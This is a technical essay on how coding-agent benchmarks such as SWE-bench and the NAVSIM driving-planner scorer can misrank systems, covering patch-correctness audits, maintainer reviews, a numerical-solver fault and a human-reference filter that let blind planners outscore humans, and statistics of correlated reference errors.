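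The reviewers also knew which patch came from the developers. This was probably unavoidable, since they used that patch to understand the fix, but it may have influenced their judgement in close cases.

Wang and colleagues used the sample to estimate how much incorrect patches that passed inflate the agents' scores. In the sample, 22 of the 77 differing patches were incorrect, which suggests that about 74 of all 260 differing patches are. Adding the 23 that only the developers' tests caught gives about 97 incorrect patches, or 11% of the 877 that passed. The three agents passed 58.5% of the tasks on average, and 11% of that is an inflation of 6.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 6.2 points.

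Both figures depend on the 77 patches being typical of the 260. For a sample of this size, the paper gives an uncertainty of about ±9 percentage points on any share it estimates. The calculation also counts all 51 uncertain patches as correct, so a range would be more informative than a single number.

More recently, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used stronger tests on a larger set of agents. They generated tests for code that the existing tests didn't reach, and created plausible but wrong patches to find further gaps. Among patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents that had passed the existing tests, the new tests rejected 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place.

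Some of that fifth of the patches may have been correct. Wu and colleagues note that the new tests drew on the developers' patches, and that in 53 of the 500 tasks the tests initially checked behaviour specific to those patches. Yu and colleagues revised or removed these tests before the main evaluation, but any they missed would still penalise a valid patch for differing from the developers' patch.

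### Asking maintainers to review the patches

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it does what the issue asks. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed patches as they would any proposed change to their projects. Two maintained the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintained the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintained the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

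The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by agents and 47 by developers that the projects had already accepted. The agents used five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from, but they might still have recognised an old fix or guessed from the style that an AI model wrote the code.

When the maintainers reviewed the developers' patches again, they accepted only 68%. Many of the rejections seem to have been over details, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the developers' patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

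This makes a single review a noisy behavioural measure. Suppose the agent's patch and the developers' patch are equally good, and a maintainer accepts each with probability 0.68, independently of the other. The maintainer will accept one and reject the other on

2 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 44%

of the tasks. If both patches pass the tests, an evaluator who relied on one review of each would flag 44% of the tasks as score ties for no good reason. The real share may be lower, because some rejections reflect consistent standards rather than chance. Having several maintainers review each patch would help separate the two.

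METR allowed for the noise by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with a rate of 34% would get 50%. It counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. Let s be the average share of tasks on which the agents passed the tests, and m the average share on which the maintainers accepted their patches. The results were

s − m = 34.9 percentage points

s − m/0.68 = 24.2 percentage points

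The standard error of the second figure is 2.7 points. Solving the two equations gives s ≈ 58% and m ≈ 23%, or about 33% after normalisation. The developers' patches get 100% on both measures after normalisation, so the agents did worse than the developers on both. But the benchmark makes the agents look much closer to the developers than the maintainers' decisions do.

The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good patches from agents as often as good patches from developers, and that they never accept bad ones. A fuller correction needs the rates of both errors, rejecting good patches and accepting bad ones.

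The gap also varied between projects: 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so there is no way to tell whether the difference comes from the project or the maintainer.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. An evaluator should decide which of these reasons count. A patch can pass the benchmark's tests and still be unacceptable because of its style, which the tests can't detect. A rejection for style therefore doesn't show that the tests failed at what they were designed to do.

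### Good patches that fail the tests

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable, so a test failure could not be reversed in the agent's favour. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%).

This is reassuring but not conclusive, because METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random. Even if it had, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. Correcting for the observed rate barely changed METR's main result.

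The study's other limits are mostly differences from real software development. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. The agents had only one attempt at each patch, whereas developers usually revise theirs after reviewers comment. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every proposed change. But METR told them not to reject patches for lacking new tests, which favoured the agents.

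METR concludes that someone who reads a benchmark score as the share of real issues an agent can resolve will overestimate how useful the agent is without human feedback. It doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches.

### Comparisons with models from 2026

Two studies from November 2026 cover much newer models, though neither had maintainers judge the patches. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured how much unnecessary code there was in passing patches from 18 models and in the developers' patches for the same tasks. They removed one block of changed code at a time, reran the benchmark's tests, and counted the block as needed if a test failed.

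By this measure, the agents did slightly better than the developers. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's patch. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three left significantly more.

The result reversed under a second measure. The benchmark's tests don't cover every kind of input, so Goel and colleagues had an AI model write extra checks for the blocks that seemed unneeded. They used these checks and the behaviour of the developers' patch to decide whether each block was needed after all.

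| How the researchers judged whether code was needed | Agents' average minus developers' average |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's tests only | +2.3 percentage points |
| Benchmark's tests, extra checks and comparison with the developers' patch | −4.5 percentage points |

The second measure isn't necessarily better. It reduced the share of the developers' code blocks counted as unneeded from 33% to 3%. Some of that reduction is surely right, because developers write code for situations that the tests don't cover. But judging code partly by its agreement with the developers' patch is likely to favour the developers.

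All the patches in this comparison had passed the tests, so each tied with its reference on score. Whether the agents' patches or the developers' fixes came out ahead depended on how the researchers measured behaviour. An evaluator can guard against this by choosing the measure in advance and checking whether a second one favours the same side.

Patch size would have been an even less reliable measure. The typical agent changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation 13%, and a maintainer may welcome both. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) found that successful patches by Claude Opus 4.6 were larger than the reference patches on one benchmark and smaller on another.

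### AI reviewers

When two fixes have the same score, an AI reviewer would be a much cheaper way than a human one to find out which is better. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches for the web framework Django that had all passed the benchmark's tests. The models could run code and write their own tests but couldn't see the developers' patch. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

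The researchers took their labels from the SWE-ABS tests and then rechecked every one. They changed 11 of the 90 labels, which left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. Eight of the relabeled patches were acceptable but had failed the stronger tests, usually because a test required a detail that the issue didn't mention.

Across all settings, the reviewers accepted a wrong patch in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected a correct one in 27 of 315. Even the best setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches. A rejection was therefore much more informative than an acceptance. An evaluator could use an AI reviewer to choose which ties to examine first, but its approval wouldn't be a good reason to dismiss a tie.

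Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers to check code. Their results may also make the reviewers look worse than they are. An AI model compared each wrong patch's failing test with the issue's text and judged that, in 32 of the 55 cases, the test might require more than the issue did. If so, some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes are reasonable readings of an unclear issue.

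### Where the benchmarks stand now

SWE-bench Verified has lost credibility, partly because of unclear issues and overly strict tests. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. Experienced engineers had audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious problems with the tests or the description in 82 of them (59.4%).

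In 49 of those tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the issue didn't specify. One task was to make a diagramming tool read Python's type annotations. The developers named their function get_annotation, and the tests import it by that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. The comparison then produces a behaviour tie if the agent's patch is as good as the developers', or a reversal if it is better. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't mention.

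OpenAI's result doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding of only one wrongly rejected patch among 27 issues, because the samples are very different. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a model often failed, so its rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and an agent can sometimes pass even a badly designed test.

The audit also found that some of the solutions were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the developers' patch, or details of it, for some tasks. On one Django task, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the issue didn't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the developers had added it. When a model has memorised the developers' patch, its own patch is no longer independent of the reference. The two will match even where the developers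 made an arbitrary choice or a mistake, and neither PatchDiff nor the benchmark's score will show anything unusual.

People still use the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed" but still describes an evaluation on 484 of the tasks. OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

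OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after another audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers identified 249. Many had the same overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions as before.

Some tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so limited that an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the automated pipeline flagged it as the main problem in 4.1%. Undeserved passes may be harder to find automatically because they leave no error message to investigate. Comparing a passing patch with the developers' patch can help show where to look.

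## Driving planners compared with recorded human driving

NAVSIM is a benchmark for the planning software in self-driving cars. Its scorer uses a recorded human driver as the reference policy. If the human broke a rule in a scene, the violation changes the score of every planner tested on that scene.

### How NAVSIM scores a path

NAVSIM uses recordings of real drives. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), NAVSIM's developers selected scenes in which a car can't simply carry on as before, about 103,000 for training and 12,000 for testing. *FlowR2A* lists the contents of each scene as camera images, laser scans, the car's own motion, a driving command, a map, the tracks of other road users and the human driver's path over the next four seconds.

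A planner receives the sensor data and the command (left, straight or right) and proposes its own four-second path. The scorer then does the following:

1. It simulates a car that tries to follow the path, and calculates the car's position every 0.1 seconds. The planner can't revise the path along the way.
2. It moves the other road users. In the first version of NAVSIM, they all repeat their recorded movements. In the second, other vehicles follow simple rules for reacting to the simulated car, while pedestrians still follow the recording.
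3. It checks the car's movements against the map and the other road users, and gives a mark from 0 to 1 on each check.
4. It combines the marks into one score.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) defines EPDMS, the score for the second version. It is a weighted average of five marks, multiplied by each of the other four.

| Check | Effect on the score | What it requires |
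|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Multiplies | The car causes no collision |
| Drivable area | Multiplies | The car stays on the road |
| Driving direction | Multiplies | The car doesn't drive the wrong way |
| Traffic lights | Multiplies | The car obeys the lights |
| Time to collision | Weight 5 | The car never gets too close to hitting another vehicle |
| Progress | Weight 5 | The car gets as far along the route as PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner |
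| Lane keeping | Weight 2 | The car stays near the centre of its lane |
| Comfort | Weight 2 | The car moves smoothly |
| Consistency | Weight 2 | Successive plans agree with each other |

Suppose a planner fails lane keeping, makes 80% of the required progress and gets full marks on everything else. Its score is

(5 × 1 + 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 13/16 ≈ 0.81

or 81 points out of 100. If the car also leaves the road, the drivable-area mark is 0 and so is the whole score.

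### The human-reference filter

Before combining the marks, the second version of NAVSIM applies a filter to each check m:

filtered mark = 1, if m(human) = 0

filtered mark = m(planner), otherwise

If the recorded human driver fails a check completely, the planner is credited with passing it. Cao and colleagues introduced this filter to avoid penalizing the planner unfairly when the map or labels are wrong, so that a car on the road appears to be off it, or when breaking the rule is reasonable, as when a driver briefly enters the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. In the example above, if a map error made both cars appear to leave the road, the planner would lose all 81 points without the filter and none with it.

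The filter doesn't account for how badly each driver broke the rule. *FPD-Drive* (2026) gives the thresholds for driving direction: full marks for less than 2 metres the wrong way, half marks for 2 to 6 metres, and zero beyond that. If the human drives 7 metres in the opposite lane, the human scores zero, so the filter gives full marks even to a planner that drives 35 metres in it. But if the human drives 5 metres in it, the human scores 0.5 and the filter doesn't apply, so a planner that copies the manoeuvre exactly loses half its score.

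Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, because human driving isn't always safe. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, measured what it filters out. They studied GTRS-Dense, a planner whose training data include NAVSIM's marks for 16,384 possible paths in every scene. A path fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of the route for 20 steps in a row, not counting intersections.

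In 9,831 training scenes, the human failed this check and the filter erased a real difference between paths that passed and paths that failed. The paths whose failures the filter disregarded typically strayed as far as 6.09 metres from the centre, compared with 1.43 metres for the human. Only 9.1% of them stayed within half a metre of the human's path throughout. These paths come from a fixed list, and a competent planner would never choose most of them, so the figures overstate how lenient the filter is in practice. The human failed at least one of five checks in 1,816 (15%) of the 12,146 test scenes, and the filter raised GTRS-Dense's score from 86.6 to 90.0.

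### Blind planners that outscored a human

In August 2026, Wei, Yu and colleagues tested whether EPDMS can distinguish planners that observe other road users from planners that don't (*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*). They wrote two blind probes and scored them on the same 12,146 test scenes, using one software and hardware setup.

The first probe, Ignore-All, receives only the car's current speed. It drives straight ahead, accelerating towards 15 metres per second. The second probe also receives the map and the intended route, and follows the lanes. Neither receives information about other road users or where the human driver went next. The scorer still uses the real positions of other road users, so a probe that hits one should lose points.

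Wei and colleagues compared the probes with human replay (the recorded human path, simulated in the same way), PDM-Closed, and the learned planner DiffusionDrive.

| Driver | Has information about other road users | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | No | 79.6 |
| Route-following probe | No | 79.2 |
| Human replay | Yes | 74.0 |
| DiffusionDrive | Yes | 73.7 |
| PDM-Closed | Yes | 67.1 |

The route-following probe beat human replay by 5.3 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 to 6.2. It beat PDM-Closed by 12.1 points (10.5 to 13.7). The two blind probes' scores were too close to tell which probe did better.

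The intervals come from a clustered bootstrap that resamples whole driving logs, because the 12,146 scenes belong to only 136 logs and scenes from the same log often share roads, weather and traffic. Wei and colleagues drew 4,000 samples and kept both drivers' scores for every scene in each sample. The intervals account for chance in which drives the benchmark contains, but not for the software configuration, which turned out to matter far more.

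Several ordinary explanations for this result failed. Ignore-All still led human replay by 5.9 points when traffic repeated its recorded movements, so the lead did not depend on other cars braking to let the blind car through. Stationary paths avoided collision penalties, so the scorer had not lost track of the other road users. Nor was driving straight just lucky, because the second probe stayed within 4 metres of the intended route in 99.0% of scenes and scored about the same.

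Ignore-All's paths also differed greatly from the human driver's. In 574 scenes where the car was closing in on a vehicle just ahead, they were on average 7.63 metres from the human's path, compared with 0.54 metres for LTFV6, another learned planner.

### How a numerical fault turned failures into passes

Before simulating a path, NAVSIM discards its speeds and estimates them again from the positions by solving a system of equations. By default it uses a pseudoinverse, a generalised form of matrix inversion. This step was unstable in the configuration that Wei and colleagues tested. For one path, it produced a starting speed of −491 metres per second (about 1,770 km/h backwards), while an accurate solution of the same equations gave 12.5 metres per second.

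The consequences followed in order:

1. The planner's path and the human's path both went through the faulty step, and both simulated cars ended up far off the road. Ignore-All's car typically strayed 68.4 km from its path, and the human's 7.2 km.
2. Both cars therefore failed the checks that compare the car's position with the road and its lanes.
3. Since the human had failed, the filter changed the planner's failures into passes.
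4. The remaining checks decided the ranking.

The share of scenes in which the filter turned a failure by Ignore-All into a pass shows where the damage was.

| Check | Failures turned into passes |
|---|---|
| Drivable area | 99.98% |
| Driving direction | 99.98% |
| Lane keeping | 99.92% |
| Time to collision | 2.63% |
| Collisions | 2.39% |

The other drivers had similar failure rates, averaging at least 99.7% across the first three checks. The rates for the last two checks are low because a car has to meet another road user to fail them, and a car several kilometres away seldom does. Ignore-All failed the collision check in 4.9% of scenes, human replay in 10.7% and PDM-Closed in 16.7%. Ignore-All's cars strayed farthest and PDM-Closed's least far, so the ranking may partly reflect how far the fault moved each car.

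### Removing the fault and the filter separately

Wei and colleagues then changed one part of the scoring at a time.

| Numerical fault | Filter | Human replay | PDM-Closed | Ignore-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | On | 74.0 | 67.1 | 79.6 |
| Present | Off | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Removed | On | 88.9 | 86.2 | 13.3 |
| Replaced when the car strays too far | On | 88.3 | 86.0 | 13.3 |

With the filter off, nearly every score was zero, which any user would notice. The filter converted those zeros into believable scores, though it did not cause the fault.

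The third row is a diagnostic that skips the faulty step and calculates speeds directly from the change in position between successive points. It uses the same calculation for the planner and the human. On this diagnostic, human replay led Ignore-All by 75.6 points (73.2 to 78.0). The route-following probe scored 45.1, well above Ignore-All and well below the human. That order is plausible, since following the road is better than driving straight but still doesn't prevent collisions.

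The last row uses the original simulation unless the car strays more than 100 metres from its path or moves more than 50 metres in one step. The car exceeded at least one of these limits in at least 99.4% of scenes, so the calculation is almost the same as the diagnostic and adds little independent evidence.

If the diagnostic scores are roughly right, the fault and the filter together raised Ignore-All's score by 66 points and lowered the human's by 15. That would be a combined scoring error of about 81 points in Ignore-All's favour, enough to reverse a 76-point difference in quality.

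The most convincing experiment used 450 scenes that NAVSIM's developers chose because the traffic was difficult. Wei and colleagues left the filter on and replaced only the equation solver. In a separate test, they kept the original solver but ran the same scorer code with newer software libraries.

| Set-up | Ignore-All | Human replay | LTFV6 | PDM-Closed | Scenes where the car went far off course | Scenes where the human failed a road check |
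|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8 | 78.8 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Direct solution | 43.9 | 62.8 | 53.1 | 60.4 | 0% | 12.9% |
| Pseudoinverse for symmetric matrices | 45.7 | 66.1 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 0% | 9.1% |
| Newer libraries | 12.5 | 98.8 | 81.2 | 87.6 | 0% | 0.0% |

All three changes kept the cars on course and put Ignore-All last. This is good evidence that the unstable solver triggered the reversal, because the filter was on throughout. But the experiment doesn't establish the correct scores, which varied widely between the changes. Human replay scored anywhere from 62.8 to 98.8, and Ignore-All was only 4.8 points behind LTFV6 in one set-up.

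### What kind of reversal this is

We know from how Wei and colleagues built the blind probes that they are worse drivers, but nobody measured each driver's behaviour in each scene. Ignoring other road users does no harm on an empty road, so a scene in which Ignore-All outscores the human isn't necessarily a reversal. The audit shows that the average scores rank the drivers in the wrong order, but applying the flagging rule to single scenes would need another measure, such as judgments from reviewers who watch both planned paths without seeing the scores.

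The diagnostic can't serve as that measure because it uses NAVSIM's own checks and filter. Wei and colleagues don't propose it as a replacement for EPDMS.

The diagnostic also shows a weakness of recorded drivers as references. Human replay scored 98.0 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, but 88.9 when they reacted to the simulated car. PDM-Closed scored about 86 either way. The replay probably lost points because a recording can't respond when other cars behave differently than they did in the original drive. An evaluator who uses recorded driving as the reference should therefore also check the results with recorded traffic.

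LTFV6's score of 0.0 on the full test set in the faulty configuration remains unexplained. The same planner scored 75.7 on the 450 scenes and 84.4 under the diagnostic. Wei and colleagues treat LTFV6's results on the full test set only as supporting evidence, partly because they had to convert its paths from another simulator's coordinates.

### Other configurations and the maintainers' response

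The audit covers one configuration, and Wei and colleagues can't say how many published scores the fault has affected, because papers rarely name the numerical libraries they used. They rescored one public result from NAVSIM's official two-stage test, which also starts the planner from artificially rendered positions near the human's endpoint. They got 41.74 with the newer libraries, almost exactly the published 41.7, and 0.0 with the faulty configuration, so the published result must have come from a working configuration.

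The two planners that have no information about their surroundings also rank last on the official leaderboard, as they should. In a snapshot from March 2026, a planner that kept its speed constant scored 11.4, and one that used only the car's recent motion scored 14.1. The other nine planners scored between 25.1 and 56.6.

Guo and colleagues appear to have published the only independent check of the fault. They simulated the human's path in all 103,288 training scenes, using the audit's software versions on an older Intel processor (Broadwell). No car strayed more than 5.53 metres from its path, and changing the solver did not change the human's scores. The software versions alone therefore don't produce the fault.

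The processor may explain the discrepancy. When Guo and colleagues recalculated the training scores on a newer Intel Sapphire Rapids processor, none of the 4,992 scenes fully matched the published scores. The difference came from OpenBLAS, a matrix library that chooses its routines based on the processor. Forcing it to use the older processor's routines made 4,991 scenes match. The audit's discrepancy could be the same fault, but we can't confirm this directly because the audit doesn't name its processor model.

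Users had reported similar problems long before the audit. In October 2024, one user traced a wrong score to the pseudoinverse and found that moving to another machine fixed it. In August 2025, another user got a score of zero on one machine and reasonable scores on a second. A maintainer asked whether the two reports were related, but nobody had answered by the time Guo and colleagues read the thread in September 2026.

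NAVSIM's maintainers don't appear to have replied publicly to the audit. The March 2026 version of their paper already warned that a newer version of the numerical library NumPy or a different filter setting can change the scores. It also discourages researchers from reporting EPDMS on the ordinary test scenes without the second stage, which is the kind of score that Wei and colleagues audited. Researchers still report such scores. For example, *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), which appeared three months after the audit, evaluates planners on the same 12,146 scenes with the filter.

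The filter also had a bug, which the maintainers fixed in September 2025. Scores from before and after the fix aren't comparable, so *DriveFuture* (2026) gives them separate names.

### Interpreting a blind probe's score

A blind probe can also score well when nothing is wrong with the scorer. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes a planner that received no current camera images but did receive the car's own motion and stored memories of the place from earlier drives. Those memories could show a crosswalk but not the pedestrian on it now. The planner scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, which has no human-reference filter. That was close to the scores of the best planners with cameras.

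The paper concludes that a planner can achieve most of the benchmark's score without seeing current traffic. This is a problem with the choice of scenes. If the right path depends mainly on the road, a planner that follows the road should score well, but its score is little evidence of how it would respond to a child running into the street. The evaluator would need more scenes in which other road users affect the right path, because better scoring wouldn't fix the problem.

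To tell the two problems apart, an evaluator can change the suspected part of the scorer and run the probe again. Ignore-All's score fell from 79.6 to 13.3 once the fault was removed, so its high score came from the scorer. If a probe's score stays the same after such checks, the evaluator should look at the scenes instead.

Using more than one probe helps. Ignore-All ignores both the route and the other road users, so a low score could be due to either. The route-following probe ignores only the other road users, so it is a more specific test. Neither probe can show that a benchmark is sound, because a scorer that ranks both last may still misjudge the planners that people want to compare.

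### What evaluators should report

Wei and colleagues recommend publishing four kinds of information before anyone interprets a ranking from a scorer that forgives failures shared with a reference:

1. The software versions and numerical libraries. The results on different Intel processors are a reason to add the processor model and the OpenBLAS routines it selects.
2. How often the reference fails each check, and how often the filter turns a planner's failure into a pass.
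3. The scores of two blind probes, one with the route and one without it.
4. Whether the simulation is stable. The estimated speeds should be physically possible, and the simulated car should stay close to the path it is meant to follow.

The second item alone would have exposed the fault. In a working configuration, the human failed at least one of the five checks in 15% of the test scenes, whereas in the faulty configuration the filter overwrote the three road checks in nearly all the scenes.

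## How the reference policy's errors change what gets flagged

A reference policy only has to behave acceptably, so it will sometimes make mistakes. A mistake can change the behavioural measure, the reference policy's own score or the candidate's score. Its effect also depends on what the evaluator wants to find. If the aim is to find misleading inputs, on which the scorer misjudges the candidate, then a flag on any other input is a false flag.

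| What the mistake affects | When it causes a false flag | When it hides a misleading input |
|---|---|---|
| The behavioural measure | The candidate avoids the mistake, and the scorer rightly rewards it | The candidate avoids the mistake, and the scorer wrongly penalises it |
| The reference policy's score | The scorer overrates the reference policy but not the candidate | The scorer overrates both |
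| The candidate's score | Rarely, if reviewers judge behaviour independently | The candidate makes the same mistake, or the scorer excuses a worse one |

### Judging behaviour by agreement

Suppose a question asks how many days February 2100 will have. The correct answer is 28, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The candidate answers 28 and the reference policy answers 29. An evaluator who measures behaviour by agreement with the reference policy will conclude that the candidate did worse. Whether the evaluator then flags the benchmark score as misleading depends on the benchmark's answer key.

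| Answer key | Score gap | Behavioural gap, judged by agreement | True behavioural gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (right) | +1 | −1 | +1 | False flag |
| 29 (wrong) | −1 | −1 | +1 | Real reversal, but no flag |

In the second row, the scorer and the reference policy make the same error. Both measurements count the candidate's correct answer as wrong, so the evaluator sees nothing unusual.

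The reference policy always agrees with itself, so a candidate scored on agreement with it can at best tie, even where the reference is wrong. In the PatchDiff study, for example, two agents' patches differed from the developers' fix only because the developers had included a change that the issue didn't need.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They used one model's answers as the key and compared the other models' resulting scores with their true accuracy. The scores were too high for models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, and too low for models that were more accurate.

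The overrating happens because models often make the same mistakes. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly. A stronger model gets those 80 right and 10 more, but it loses credit for the extra 10 because the judge got them wrong. Both get the last 10 wrong, but they give the same answer to 6 of them, so the judge marks those 6 correct. The stronger model's judged score is 86, although its true score is 90. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, all of them questions that the judge also got right. It matches the judge on 12 of the 20 questions that both get wrong, so its judged score is 72. Grading against the judge's answers therefore reduces the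 difference between the two models from 30 points to 14.

### When the scorer overrates the reference policy

Independent reviewers avoid that problem, but a reversal still doesn't show which policy's score is wrong. Suppose the candidate deserves 70 points and gets 70. The reference policy deserves 50 but gets 80, because it ends every reply with a polite summary and the scorer gives credit for that. The score gap is −10 and the behavioural gap is +20, so there is a reversal, but the scorer misjudged only the reference policy. An evaluator who responded by raising the candidate's score would make an accurate score wrong.

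A second reference policy can help locate the error. Suppose it deserves 60 points and gets 60. Its score is consistent with the candidate's but forms a reversal with the first reference policy's. Both reversals involve the first reference policy, so its score is the most likely to be wrong, though the scorer could instead have underrated the other two.

### When the scorer uses the reference policy

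Some benchmarks use the reference policy's output as the correct answer. Suppose a program has to determine whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are on a line if the angle is 0° or 180°. If the reference program checks only for 0°, the benchmark stores the wrong answer whenever the angle is 180°.

A correct candidate fails on inputs that the reference program gets wrong, while the reference passes by construction. If reviewers judge the answers independently, they will rate the candidate higher, and the evaluator will rightly flag a reversal. But a candidate with the same fault as the reference also passes. The two then have the same benchmark score and the same reviewer rating, so the evaluator doesn't flag the candidate's undeserved pass.

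A scorer can also excuse a system's failure on a check when the reference policy failed the same check. NAVSIM, for instance, gives planners full marks on any check that the recorded human driver failed completely.

Other scorers measure performance relative to the reference. Suppose the score is the reference program's running time divided by the candidate's. The reference takes 10 seconds because of a careless loop, although a competent program would take 4. A candidate that takes 8 seconds scores 1.25 when it should score 0.5. The candidate is faster than the reference, so there is no reversal, but every candidate's score is 2.5 times too high. Comparing the signs of two gaps can't detect an error that scales all scores equally.

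### How many flags are right

Even a fairly reliable reference policy can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 inputs, of which 30 are misleading. The comparison flags 80% of these, or 24. The reference policy's errors also cause false flags on 5% of the other 970, or about 48. Of the roughly 72 flags, about a third are correct.

In general, if π is the share of misleading inputs, s the share of them that the comparison flags, and f the false-flag rate on the rest, then

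share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The result depends heavily on π. If 300 of the 1,000 inputs were misleading, which is close to the share of SWE-bench Pro tasks that OpenAI estimated were broken, the same reference policy would produce 240 real flags and 35 false ones, so about 87% of the flags would be right.

One way to reduce false flags is to require two reference policies to agree. If their errors are independent, both will flag 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the misleading inputs and only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the other inputs. The table compares this case with less favourable assumptions, using the original 30 misleading inputs.

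| Rule | Misleading inputs flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference policy | 24.0 | 48.5 | 33% |
| Both agree, independent errors | 19.2 | 2.4 | 89% |
| Both agree, half of the second's false flags coincide with the first's | 19.2 | 24.3 | 44% |
| Either one flags, independent errors | 28.8 | 94.6 | 23% |

Requiring the two reference policies to agree misses more real cases, and it may improve accuracy only a little if the policies aren't independent. The third row assumes that they still catch misleading inputs independently. If they also miss exactly the same misleading inputs, they catch 24, and half of the flags are right.

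Raw agreement between two reference policies says little about independence. Jarmak gives the example of two graders that pass everything. They always agree, even if the work is bad. In the table's second row, the two reference policies make the same decision on 90.5% of the inputs that aren't misleading, mostly because neither flags them. In the third row, they do so on 95%. Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance, separates the two cases better:

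κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It is 0 in the first case and (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47 in the second.

To apply this, an evaluator needs inputs on which people have confirmed the candidate's score. On 200 such inputs, each reference policy would raise about 10 false flags. The policies would share one of these flags or none if their errors were independent, and about five with the dependence in the third row.

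### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers sometimes run several separately written programs and use the majority output, a technique called N-version programming. It works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs do, using 27 that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other.

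Each program examined simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million randomly generated tests and compared their output with that of a "gold" program, which had already gone through several million tests. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's.

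Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer has limited precision. More than one forgot that an angle of 180° also means a straight line. That oversight caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases too. Programs from both universities shared faults, so choosing programmers from different places hadn't prevented shared mistakes.

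The gold program could have been wrong too. If it had shared a mistake with all 27 programs, the experiment would have recorded no failures. Knight and Leveson point out that this would only have strengthened their conclusion, but on a benchmark it would hide undeserved passes. Their results offer some reassurance about the gold program, because at most eight programs disagreed with it on any test. If it was ever wrong, at least 19 of the 27 made the same mistake.

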